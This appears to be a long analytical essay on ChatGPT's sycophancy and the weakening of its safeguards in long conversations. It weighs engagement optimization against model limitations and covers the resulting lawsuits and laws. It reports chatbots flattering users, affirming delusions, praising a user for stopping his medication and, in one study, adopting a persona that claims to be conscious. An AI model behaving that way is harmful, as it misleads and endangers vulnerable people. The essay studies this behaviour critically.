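The best evidence that a safeguard weakens is for the correction of false beliefs and bad plans, which weakened in the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm. The evidence for refusals is mixed. Training on hearts put some pressure on justified refusals, but training for warmth left refusals of plainly harmful requests intact. None of these studies tested whether training on approval makes a chatbot less likely to refer someone in danger to a crisis line.

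Cheng and colleagues also tested each model only once, so their results can't show drift. Choosing models by user preference or retention would weaken safeguards mainly from one version to the next. Any effect within a single conversation would have to be indirect. For example, a more agreeable model might make its first concession sooner.

### Heavy use and worse outcomes

OpenAI's research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is often cited as evidence that using ChatGPT more is bad for people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how, in the autumn of 2024, the researchers tested whether a new, more humanlike voice affected users' emotional wellbeing. They analyzed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long trial with 981 people recruited to use it daily. The voice made no difference, but the people with the worst mental and social outcomes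 were on average those who used ChatGPT the most. The heaviest users' conversations also had more emotional content, and sometimes included pet names and discussions of AI consciousness.

This result doesn't show that heavy use caused the bad outcomes, although it looks like strong support for the critics. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more because they are lonely. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are lonely before they start using it, and half of them become heavy users, compared with a tenth of the other 800. Of the 180 heavy users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 12% of the light users. The heavy users look worse off even though ChatGPT has made nobody lonelier, and they would still look worse off if it had comforted some of the lonely users.

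A third factor could also produce the pattern. Losing a job, for example, gives someone more time to use the chatbot and more reason to be unhappy. Or the influence could run both ways, with lonely people turning to the chatbot and then seeing less of their friends. The trial doesn't rule out these explanations, because people largely chose how much to use ChatGPT. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by paying a random half of daily users to stop for a month.

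The critics don't need this result, because they only have to show that something can make people more willing to return without making them better off. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues come close to showing this, because the endorsement that made people keener to come back also made them less willing to repair a relationship. The month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests the same.

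Retention numbers are also a very poor way to detect rare harm. Suppose 10,000 people each open ChatGPT on three days a week, for a total of 30,000 daily visits. By OpenAI's estimate, seven of them (0.07%) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all seven start using it every day, the total rises by 28 visits, or less than 0.1%, while a 5% growth target would require 1,500. A company pursuing that target gains almost nothing from people in crisis, so it is unlikely that anyone would try to attract them. The increase is also too small for anyone looking only at the total to notice that seven people had got worse.

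### How much of the argument holds

There is strong evidence that OpenAI tracks return visits and sets growth targets, and the company confirms the tracking. There is also good evidence that many people approve of validation they shouldn't get, at least right after getting it, and that wanting to return is different from being better off.

The weakest step in the argument is from user approval to return visits. People may rate a flattering model highly at first but stop using it within a month, and the only direct evidence that flattery brings them back is an unpublished test result described by four employees. The claim about safeguards is only partly supported, because the research shows more clearly that models correct users less than that they refuse fewer requests or make fewer crisis referrals. How much user preferences shape a release depends on the company. They shaped OpenAI's release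 in April 2025, when the company had no sycophancy test to weigh against them, and apparently had less influence once it had one.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the critics' conclusion. A company that trains on users' approval, or chooses versions by how often people return, risks making its chatbot worse at telling people they are wrong unless it also measures inappropriate agreement and is willing to give up some growth to reduce it. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claims that engagement optimization makes sycophancy inevitable or that OpenAI profits from users in crisis.

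## Telling a model limitation from a product choice

Training on users' approval can make a chatbot worse at correcting people, but safeguards also weaken in laboratory tests of models that have no users to retain. Both sides of the dispute therefore have evidence, and each calls its explanation "the cause" of ChatGPT's failures. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "cause".

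### Three meanings of "the cause"

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 told a user it was proud of him when he said he was going to stop taking his medication. The immediate cause was that the model's weights and the text in its context made those words likely. That is true of every chatbot reply, good or bad, so it doesn't help assign fault.

A cause can also be a condition without which the failure would not have happened. The thumbs-up signal was a cause in this sense if the model would have sent the man to his doctor had OpenAI trained it without that signal. Most failures have many such conditions, including some that nobody would blame, such as the man's internet connection.

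A cause can also be a decision that someone could have made differently. For example, OpenAI could have held back the update when its testers said it felt off.

OpenAI described a model limitation when it wrote that safety training may degrade in long conversations, while its critics mostly talk about the company's product decisions. Both can contribute to the same reply.

Considering two hypothetical changes separately helps to tell a model limitation from a product choice. In the first, the company removes the engagement metric and changes nothing else. In the second, the metric stays but the model is better at keeping its safeguards. If only the second change would have prevented the failure, the cause is a model limitation. If only the first would have, the cause is the company's choice to use the metric. If either change alone would have prevented the failure, it needed both conditions.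 If neither would have, each condition was enough by itself or something else was responsible.

Nobody has published an answer to both questions for ChatGPT. Meta's experiment with hearts comes closest to answering the first. In it, otherwise identical models got somewhat lower safety scores when their training rewarded hearts. OpenAI could repeat the training of its April update without the thumbs-up signal, but hasn't reported doing so.

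### When the causes multiply each other

Even complete data might not show how much each cause contributed. These invented failure rates are for one chatbot under four conditions:

| | Ordinary reward | Validating reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 2% | 6% |
| Long conversations | 5% | 20% |

Long conversations alone add 3 percentage points to the baseline of 2%, and the validating reward alone adds 4. If these effects simply added, the rate with both would be 9%, but it is 20%. The other 11 points appear only when both causes are present. This could happen if the reward makes a first concession more likely and a long conversation leaves more time for it to lead to others.

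Each side can now quote an accurate number that supports its case. A critic can say that removing the reward would cut the rate from 20% to 5%, so the reward accounts for 15 points. The company can say that removing long conversations would cut it to 6%, so length accounts for 14. These add up to 29 points, but the rate is only 18 points above the baseline. The total is too high because both sides count the same 11 points.

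Dividing those 11 points between length and the reward requires a further convention. One option is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a cause's effect over every order in which the causes could be added. Length adds 3 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, for an average of 8.5. The reward adds 4 or 15, for an average of 9.5, which brings the total to 18. This method splits the 11 points equally, which may seem fair, but other splits are also consistent with the failure rates.

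The size of the joint effect also depends on whether we assume the separate effects add or multiply. Length multiplies the baseline by 2.5 and the reward multiplies it by 3, so if the effects multiply, the predicted rate with both is 15%. That leaves 5 percentage points unexplained, compared with 11 if the effects add.

The division hardly matters for prevention, because fixing either cause removes most of the failures. To measure the four rates for a real chatbot, a company would have to train two models that differ only in the reward and test each in short and long conversations.

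### What each explanation predicts

Without such an experiment, it helps to look at cases where the two explanations predict different results. The table presents each explanation as if the other played no part.

| Where to look | If a model limitation is the main cause | If engagement optimization is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| First replies | Mostly safe, because the context is short | Already too agreeable |
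| Long neutral conversations | Safeguards weaken here too | Little change, because there is nothing to validate |
| Companion personas | No worse than an ordinary assistant after an equally long conversation | Worse, especially when the user wants to leave |
| Models without a consumer product | About as many failures | Fewer failures |

Chatbots' first replies are safer for some risks than for others. When users disclose suicidal thoughts, chatbots almost always recommend help in their first reply, which fits a limitation that appears later in the conversation. First replies to delusions are less reliable. The Washington Times (2026) reports on a study in *JAMA Psychiatry* that tested ChatGPT with 79 statements a person with psychosis might plausibly make and 79 comparison statements. Every version tested often responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements, and the free version was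 the most likely to affirm them. Conversation length can't explain these responses. Engagement optimization might, but a company may also give free users a weaker model because it costs less to run, which is a product choice that has little to do with keeping people talking.

Meta's experiments are evidence against the simplest form of the limitation, that conversation length alone makes a chatbot less safe. In them, 32,000 tokens of technical questions slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. That result doesn't cover crisis referrals, and a better test for those would put 300 messages of coding help before a user's first mention of suicidal thoughts.

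Safety drift in companion apps seems to come from engagement optimization, since several of the apps send pleading messages when users say goodbye. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, wrote that Character.AI's companions "are programmed to please, and they depend on pleasing you", according to Axios' *Mixed messages on AI for teens* (2025). But the organization also saw sycophancy in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. A devoted persona can also make a model more agreeable, whatever the company's reason for offering it. To separate the persona's effect from that of engagement optimization, researchers would have to give one model the same user messages with and without the persona.

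Models unconnected to a consumer product are hard to find. Meta, Google and OpenAI all run consumer chatbots and may have trained their open-weight models on similar data. Testing these models in a laboratory therefore removes the app but not necessarily its influence on training. Fully open models in which researchers traced sycophancy mostly to earlier stages of training provide a better test, and that finding favors a model limitation over a product choice as the explanation.

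Two models from one developer can also differ greatly. Moore and colleagues found delusional content in about 13% of the replies from a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model, and in substantially more of the replies from a much larger version. Neither explanation predicts this difference. The small model wasn't safe either, since it discouraged harm in only 5% of the cases where it should have.

### Confounds

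People in distress may choose long conversations, just as lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so long conversations can look dangerous even if their length does no harm. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving different models the same conversation.

The dates of reported cases are a poor guide to their cause too, because OpenAI released two GPT-4o updates and a much larger memory within a month in spring 2025. Public attention was also growing, so some of the increase in reported cases may be due only to more people reporting them.

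Choosing test excerpts for their harmful content can make a chatbot look worse in the real product than in the laboratory. In the original chats that Moore and colleagues collected, 86.2% of the relevant replies contained delusional content. Most came from GPT-4o, but when the researchers ran GPT-4o on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50.3%. They suggest that ChatGPT's memory and system prompt may account for some of the gap. But they had picked the excerpts because they showed the harmful behavior, and that alone would produce a gap. If someone rolls 600 dice, keeps only the sixes and rolls those again, only about a sixth will come up six.

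The product can still matter. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports large differences between the API and the ordinary chat interface across 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. In the chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. The paper concludes that company policy influences these behaviors. That is probably true, but GPT-5 was also a newer model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of policy from those of a better model.

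### One conversation, five models

The most useful comparison between developers is *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), from the City University of New York and King's College London. The study started with a 116-turn conversation between GPT-5 and a researcher playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, GPT-5 had adopted the name Anima, claimed to be becoming conscious and started helping Lee record evidence for his belief.

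They then gave five models either none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it, followed by a message from Lee. In one message he proposed to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another to cut off his family. Human raters who didn't know which model wrote each reply scored it from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risky behavior, such as accepting the delusion, and safe behavior, such as referring Lee to someone who could help. The table shows average scores across the three conversation lengths.

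| Model | Company | Risk | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | OpenAI | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose as it was given more of the conversation, from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half of it and 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became safer, with safety scores that rose significantly with more history. Grok had little room to get worse because it already scored 1.65 for risk on Lee's first message.

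A long delusional conversation is therefore not enough to make a model fail. Commercial pressure isn't enough either, since all five models come from companies that compete for users. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that reinforcing delusions is a "preventable alignment failure". The evidence supports this well for models released in late 2025, but it doesn't show that OpenAI knew how to prevent the failure when it built GPT-4o. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Luke Nicholls calls the progress "evidence for technological feasibility" and says he is somewhat sympathetic to the companies because he doesn't think they anticipated these harms.

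The GPT-4o in this test was the original release, almost a year older than the sycophantic updates, and it ran without memory or a custom system prompt. Its safeguards therefore weakened without the product changes of spring 2025, though Nicholls and colleagues think those changes may have made the consequences worse. The test doesn't rule out engagement optimization as a cause, because OpenAI may already have been training the model on users' choices.

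The study has only one fictional user and, with few exceptions, one reply for each combination of model, history and message. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* also objects that the conversation followed an adaptive script and that the AI itself was not an object of the delusion. The first objection matters little, because all five models read the same finished conversation. The second is hard to reconcile with the study's use of a chatbot called Anima that claims to be waking up.

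GPT-5 produced the conversation in September 2025, and GPT-5.2, which resisted it, came out in December. The two models weren't tested the same way, because the researcher drew GPT-5 in step by step, while GPT-5.2 read the result all at once. Still, OpenAI seems to have made a lot of progress in three months without changing how it makes money.

### OpenAI's newer models and its older ones

Moore and colleagues found delusional content in 32.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, about 50% of those from its successor GPT-4o, and 15.6% of those from the much later GPT-5.4. If the failures came from a lack of ability, each more capable model should fail less often, so the rise suggests that something in GPT-4o's training made it worse, though the study can't show what.

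Letting a model reason for longer before it replies didn't clearly help either. At GPT-5.4's high reasoning setting, none of the changes in the broad categories was statistically distinguishable from zero. OpenAI writes in its report on the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol that it runs its mental health tests at the lowest reasoning settings because these reflect the vast majority of use. That makes sense for testing a product, since few people in crisis will have changed the setting.

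OpenAI's measurements show large improvements, but their size depends on the grader. In October 2025, OpenAI had clinicians compare its new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o, and had an automated grader compare the new version with the August version of GPT-5. The table shows how much less often the new version gave unacceptable replies. The automated figures are calculated from the rates OpenAI published.

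| Subject | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated grader, compared with August GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 94% |

The two columns have different starting points, so they don't have to match. But OpenAI used the same written definitions of good behavior to train the model and to track its performance, which could inflate the automated scores. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so their figures aren't exact either.

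A year later, OpenAI reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends. This doesn't mean that 99% of conversations are safe, because a long conversation contains many replies. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of failing, about 39% of 50-reply conversations would contain at least one failure. The true share would be lower if failures cluster in a few conversations, as they probably do.

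Outside tests also show progress. Transluce, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users more realistic by sending Transluce anonymized patterns from real chats. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with tasks such as a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent, often supplying the text in the same reply that urged the user to seek support.

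Progress has been easier on explicit crises than on subtle ones. The Stanford laboratory that found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o, but still weak in longer conversations, also worked with Common Sense Media to assess ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that all four had improved on explicit suicide and self-harm content but consistently failed to recognize other conditions that affect young people.

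### ChatGPT for Teens

An update meant to protect users can also weaken a safeguard. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* tested the same prompts before and after the launch. Psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

| Share of replies to those 201 prompts | Before | After |
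|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies with a hotline fell much more steeply on some subjects. It dropped from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use. The fall in replies with any resource amounts to about six prompts and may be noise. The reviewers judged much of ChatGPT's writing clinically sound, and it did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in the tests. Common Sense Media still rated it an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

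The figures don't show that the teen settings caused the decline. Common Sense Media notes that they would also reflect any change in the underlying model between July and late September, and OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August. The organization also warns against comparing its 2025 and 2026 ratings to measure change, because it expanded its tests in between.

The changes also don't look like a simple attempt to raise engagement. Before the launch, nearly all replies to these prompts contained a question, usually to check on the user's safety. Afterwards, only 13% contained one. A company that only wanted teenagers to keep writing would be unlikely to remove the questions, although ChatGPT still offered to continue the conversation.

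### Improvement under commercial pressure

OpenAI reduced sycophancy while pursuing growth targets, so neither the technology nor the wish for more users makes weak safeguards inevitable. But the improvement doesn't show that the pressure to grow was harmless. In the invented example, a company cuts the failure rate from 20% to 6% by making its model as reliable in long conversations as in short ones, without changing the validating reward. Removing the reward instead would have cut the rate to 5%, so the reward did contribute to the failures, though an outsider who saw only the first fix might conclude that it didn't.

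The pressure on OpenAI also changed. In early 2025, a flattering model seemed likely to attract more users with little visible downside. By late 2026, it could bring lawsuits from families and state governments. Safeguards may have improved partly because failures had become expensive. If so, OpenAI might neglect a safeguard whose failure costs it nothing.

Engagement features can also increase harm without making the chatbot fail more often. Nicholls told 404 Media that people who are more attached to a chatbot may trust it more, and so give more weight to its false claims. If he is right, two products could give identical replies and still do different amounts of harm.

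OpenAI's product tests can also appear during a crisis. In a simulated psychosis conversation, after the tester had described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. OpenAI may discard such answers, but if it doesn't, the preferences of someone in a psychotic state could help shape the next model.

### When a known limitation becomes a choice

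Critics can grant that safeguards weaken for technical reasons and still hold OpenAI responsible, by arguing that leaving a known limitation in place is a choice. This is persuasive if the company knew about the problem and could have done something better about it. If OpenAI had no better option, it had no choice to make, and if it didn't know about the problem, critics would have to argue instead that it should have looked harder.

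Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that "there are always going to be failures". This supports an objection to treating every known defect as a product choice. Some defects take a long time to fix, and a hasty repair can introduce new ones. If every known defect counted as a choice to harm people, no company could offer a chatbot. Schwettmann recommends that developers anticipate failures instead of trying to build a perfect model.

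A company still working on a repair can reasonably raise this objection, but that doesn't justify carrying on as before. In the meantime, it can warn users, move sensitive conversations to a safer model or stop offering the worst one. Paying subscribers could still choose GPT-4o until February 2026, almost six months after OpenAI admitted the weakness in long conversations and more than three months after it reported that newer models had largely overcome it. By then, offering a model with that limitation was a choice, because OpenAI had a safer one. This may have been defensible, since many users wanted GPT-4o and OpenAI was moving some sensitive conversations elsewhere.

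Interim measures have drawbacks too. A strict limit on conversation length could cut off a suicidal person in the middle of asking for help. But some measures need no scientific progress, such as basing break reminders on a user's total time across chats. OpenAI can count those hours even if it doesn't yet know how to keep a model's judgment steady through a night-long conversation. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, Common Sense Media's testers saw only two break reminders, both in chats with more than 150 messages. Testers who sent almost 400 prompts over three hours, split among several shorter chats, saw none.

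## How courts and legislators assign the cause

In an American product liability case against OpenAI, the main question is whether the company could reasonably have built a safer chatbot. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic one. A weakness in long conversations can count as a design defect just as a reward for flattery can, because the company built both into its product. Motive matters more when a jury considers punitive damages, and what the company told its customers matters most when a state accuses it of deception.

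### What a plaintiff must prove

In a design defect case, the plaintiff must show that the product's design was unsafe and caused an injury. Many states apply strict liability, so a company can be liable even if it was careful. Plaintiffs usually add a negligence claim, which requires them to show that the company failed to take reasonable care.

Courts use three main tests of whether a design is unsafe:

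- The product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
- The risks of the design outweigh its benefits.
- A reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that the company could have made, would have reduced or avoided the harm, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

States differ on which tests they accept, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on all three. California, where the Raines sued, is relatively favorable to plaintiffs. Its supreme court ruled in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that a plaintiff can use either of the first two tests. Under the second, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

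A jury might weigh the harm a safety measure would prevent against its cost, including the cost of false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that moving emotional conversations to a more cautious model would prevent ten serious injuries a year, each valued at $5 million. If the change costs $20 million in computing power, leaving it out looks unreasonable, because the change would prevent $50 million of harm. But if the cautious model also spoils harmless conversations worth $60 million to the people having them, the total cost is $80 million, and leaving the change out looks reasonable.

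In California, a plaintiff has to show that the chatbot's design was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause. If long conversations and training that rewarded validation together made a chatbot fail, a court wouldn't need to divide the blame between them, since the same company is responsible for both. Proving that the chatbot's replies caused the injury is harder when the user was already ill.

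### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability law applies only to products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't one. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made this argument in a Florida federal court, in three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company also argued that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a related motion, in which OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

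The best-known ruling on this question came in a lawsuit against Character.AI, which Megan Garcia filed in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

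Claims about sycophancy involve both design and speech. The decision to reward thumbs-up ratings in training looks like design, but the harm reached the user through words. A plaintiff therefore has a safer claim when objecting to the training process than to a particular sentence.

The ruling didn't resolve whether Character.AI was defective, and no jury decided the question. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. Conway's ruling doesn't bind the judge in the shooting cases, who sits in a different federal district. In late November OpenAI was still asking that judge to dismiss the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

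### Which safer design was available

Florida proposes two alternatives to ChatGPT's design. The first is a chatbot without the "harm-causing features" described in the complaint, but this proposal is too vague to test. The second is for OpenAI to have done the safety testing its scientists recommended and kept its safety research teams. That would have been a better way to run the company, but it doesn't specify a different chatbot design.

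Research found that GPT-4o went along with the delusions in a long conversation, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 resisted them, so a safer model is possible. But those two models came out in late 2025, and a plaintiff hurt in the spring of that year must point to a safer design that was feasible then.

One of OpenAI's older models may be a better candidate. In tests by Moore and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo produced delusional content less often than GPT-4o, which replaced it. OpenAI can't argue that GPT-4 Turbo was impossible to build, because it had already released it, but it can argue that the model was less useful in other ways. GPT-4 Turbo also failed a third of the time, so it was hardly safe. For the April 2025 update, the obvious alternative is the same update without the thumbs-up signal, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how that version would have behaved.

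The Raines' alternative for conversations about suicide is the refusal rule that they say OpenAI abandoned in May 2024. If they can prove that the rule existed and worked as they describe, they should have little trouble showing that the alternative was feasible. They would still need to show that refusing would have made their son safer.

OpenAI's later improvements may also become evidence. In federal court, a plaintiff can't use a later safety measure to prove that the earlier design was defective, but can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. California's supreme court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's similar bar doesn't apply to strict liability. The Raines may therefore be able to use GPT-5's better test results to prove that the earlier design was defective, which plaintiffs in federal court can't do.

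### The Raines and other private plaintiffs

In its formal answer to the Raines, filed in November 2025, OpenAI argued that their son had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, which required minors to have a parent's consent and forbade users to get around safeguards. It also argued that he had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

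The terms of use are a weak defense because OpenAI could surely have foreseen that teenagers would ignore them. His earlier suicidal thoughts are directly relevant to causation. The 100 referrals could help either side, since they suggest both that a safeguard kept working and that the model had repeatedly detected danger while the conversations continued.

The Raines' claim that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules matters most for punitive damages, which punish a company instead of compensating the injured person. In California, punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a much higher standard than the one for liability. A company that removed a safeguard to keep teenagers talking could well owe punitive damages as well as compensation, while one that failed to notice a weakness in long conversations might owe only compensation.

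Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. Four suits concerned deaths by suicide, and survivors of mental health crises brought the other three. One survivor, Allan Brooks, came to believe over several weeks that he had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern encryption. According to the Florida Attorney General, the chatbot told Brooks he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

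The subscription is the most direct link between validation and revenue in these complaints. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained the model to make such sales, because a chatbot might recommend the paid version for the extra computing power it did offer. Adler's percentages show how persistently the chatbot agreed in one extreme case.

Later plaintiffs describe the cause in different ways. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a man with bipolar disorder who sued in July 2026. He alleges that a lack of safeguards led to replies that deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes a suit over the death of a 15-year-old, which alleges both that the safeguards were insufficient and that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximize engagement. Plaintiffs can allege both because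 they don't have to choose between a model limitation and a product choice before seeing the company's records.

Many of the private suits now form a single coordinated proceeding in California, which lets one judge manage the questions they share. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group behind many of the suits, had filed a dozen complaints with other lawyers before adding four more on 14 October 2026. Each case keeps its own facts, so a plaintiff who talked to GPT-4o in 2024 may still have a very different case from one who used the April 2025 update.

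### How a consumer-protection claim differs

States can sue under consumer-protection laws without proving that a safer design existed. They usually have to show that the company misled people or treated them unfairly. Florida's test for deception is whether a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. Its test for unfairness includes whether the practice causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

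A deception claim depends mainly on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time. In its complaint, Florida quotes a promotional claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and argues that OpenAI knew this was false. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that safeguards may weaken in long conversations. That admission could help the state, especially if internal records show that the company knew much earlier. But it also made the weakness public, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI concealed it afterwards.

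Research on how people perceive flattery is more useful for assessing unfairness. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described a sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. People can't easily avoid flattery that they mistake for honesty, although some users clearly noticed it in April 2025.

Florida's law allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. "Willful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state doesn't have to prove that the company planned it. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 users, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion.

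Florida's complaint describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI introduced in 2025 to prolong conversations and gain subscriptions and training data. This part of the complaint is weaker than the claims about safety promises. OpenAI withdrew its most sycophantic update within days, which would be odd if the update had been working as intended. Florida also says that GPT-4o introduced memory, but OpenAI began testing memory three months before it launched that model. The complaint cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no, but that ratio doesn't show how often it should have said no.

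Florida has a stronger argument that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o. It alleges that the company cut months of testing to a single week so that it could launch the day before a rival Google model, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. But the state relies partly on objections from the team that tested for catastrophic risks. Another month of those tests might not have revealed that the model flattered people, so the state still has to connect the rushed launch to the harm.

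### Twelve states and more than one theory

The eight states that sued on 14 October 2026 allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They want courts to make OpenAI change how it treats young users, pay penalties and give up profits made from young people who were harmed. They also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, a claim usually made about conduct that endangers a whole community. Some of their demands, such as limits on AI that improves itself, have little to do with how chatbots treat users in distress.

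Arizona makes one of the most specific claims about engagement. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and maximize the time people spend on it. "Uniquely" will be hard to prove, because researchers have found sycophancy in many companies' models, and Grok scored worse than GPT-4o in Nicholls and colleagues' comparison. The evidence about time spent is also weaker than the evidence that OpenAI tracks return visits. Arizona might do better to argue that ChatGPT was far more sycophantic than its users had reason to expect.

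Texas, which sued later that month, emphasizes inadequate development more. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of releasing an undertrained product without adequate guardrails while seeking market dominance. If Texas is right, more or better training might have prevented the failures, whereas Arizona's account suggests that some of the training was the problem. Both accounts can be true, but supporting each one requires different evidence.

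OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to the eight states by pointing to the company's protections for different age groups and its plans to improve them (Mint, 2026). OpenAI told Texas that it supports rules for the whole industry, not just one company. That is a reasonable policy position, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled its customers.

Oregon and California brought the number of states that had sued to twelve in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's suit is over deceptive safety claims and risky model development. The states' and private plaintiffs' claims were still allegations in early December 2026. Because the states sued separately, courts could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

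### The evidence that social media cases had

Recent cases against Meta show that juries can accept claims about harmful design. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found that the company's products harmed children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta’s attempts to quash star witness* (2026). A New Mexico judge later added more than $500 million to a $375 million award and ordered Meta to change its products for young users. Meta appealed both cases. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta later agreed to an $18 billion settlement with states over children's safety.

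The comparison with social media has limits, because social media companies mostly arrange material that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes its own replies. This difference may weaken OpenAI's position, since Section 230, the federal law that often shields platforms from liability, applies to content that someone else provided.

Florida's 83-page complaint against OpenAI relies largely on journalism, published research and other plaintiffs' complaints for its claims about engagement. It contains no internal retention figures, A/B test results or records of why OpenAI released a particular version. States suing Meta also had a whistleblower and the company's internal documents.

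The complaint cites some private material, including a diary kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which became evidence in Elon Musk's separate suit against the company. In a 2017 entry, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The entry shows that he thought about getting rich, but not that OpenAI chose a model eight years later because its flattery brought users back.

*OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026) reports that a coalition of states asked OpenAI for documents in June 2026. That request may bring out more useful records. The most valuable would be the A/B results for HH and the discussion that led to its release, which could show how much HH's return rate influenced the decision and whether anyone connected that rate with the flattery.

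### Laws on behavior and laws on engagement

The rules legislators choose reflect an assumption about what caused past failures, though legislators don't have to prove it. Crisis protocols, reminders and tests address the chatbot's behavior, while bans on techniques for prolonging use address the company's incentive to keep people talking.

| Rule | Chatbot's behavior | Prolonging use |
|---|---|---|
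| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Crisis protocol; notice at least every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human | No direct limit |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Published crisis protocol; for known minors, a notice every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | For known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break |
| Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026 | Crisis protocol; notice that the chatbot isn't human | For minors, a ban on manipulative techniques for building attachment or prolonging use |
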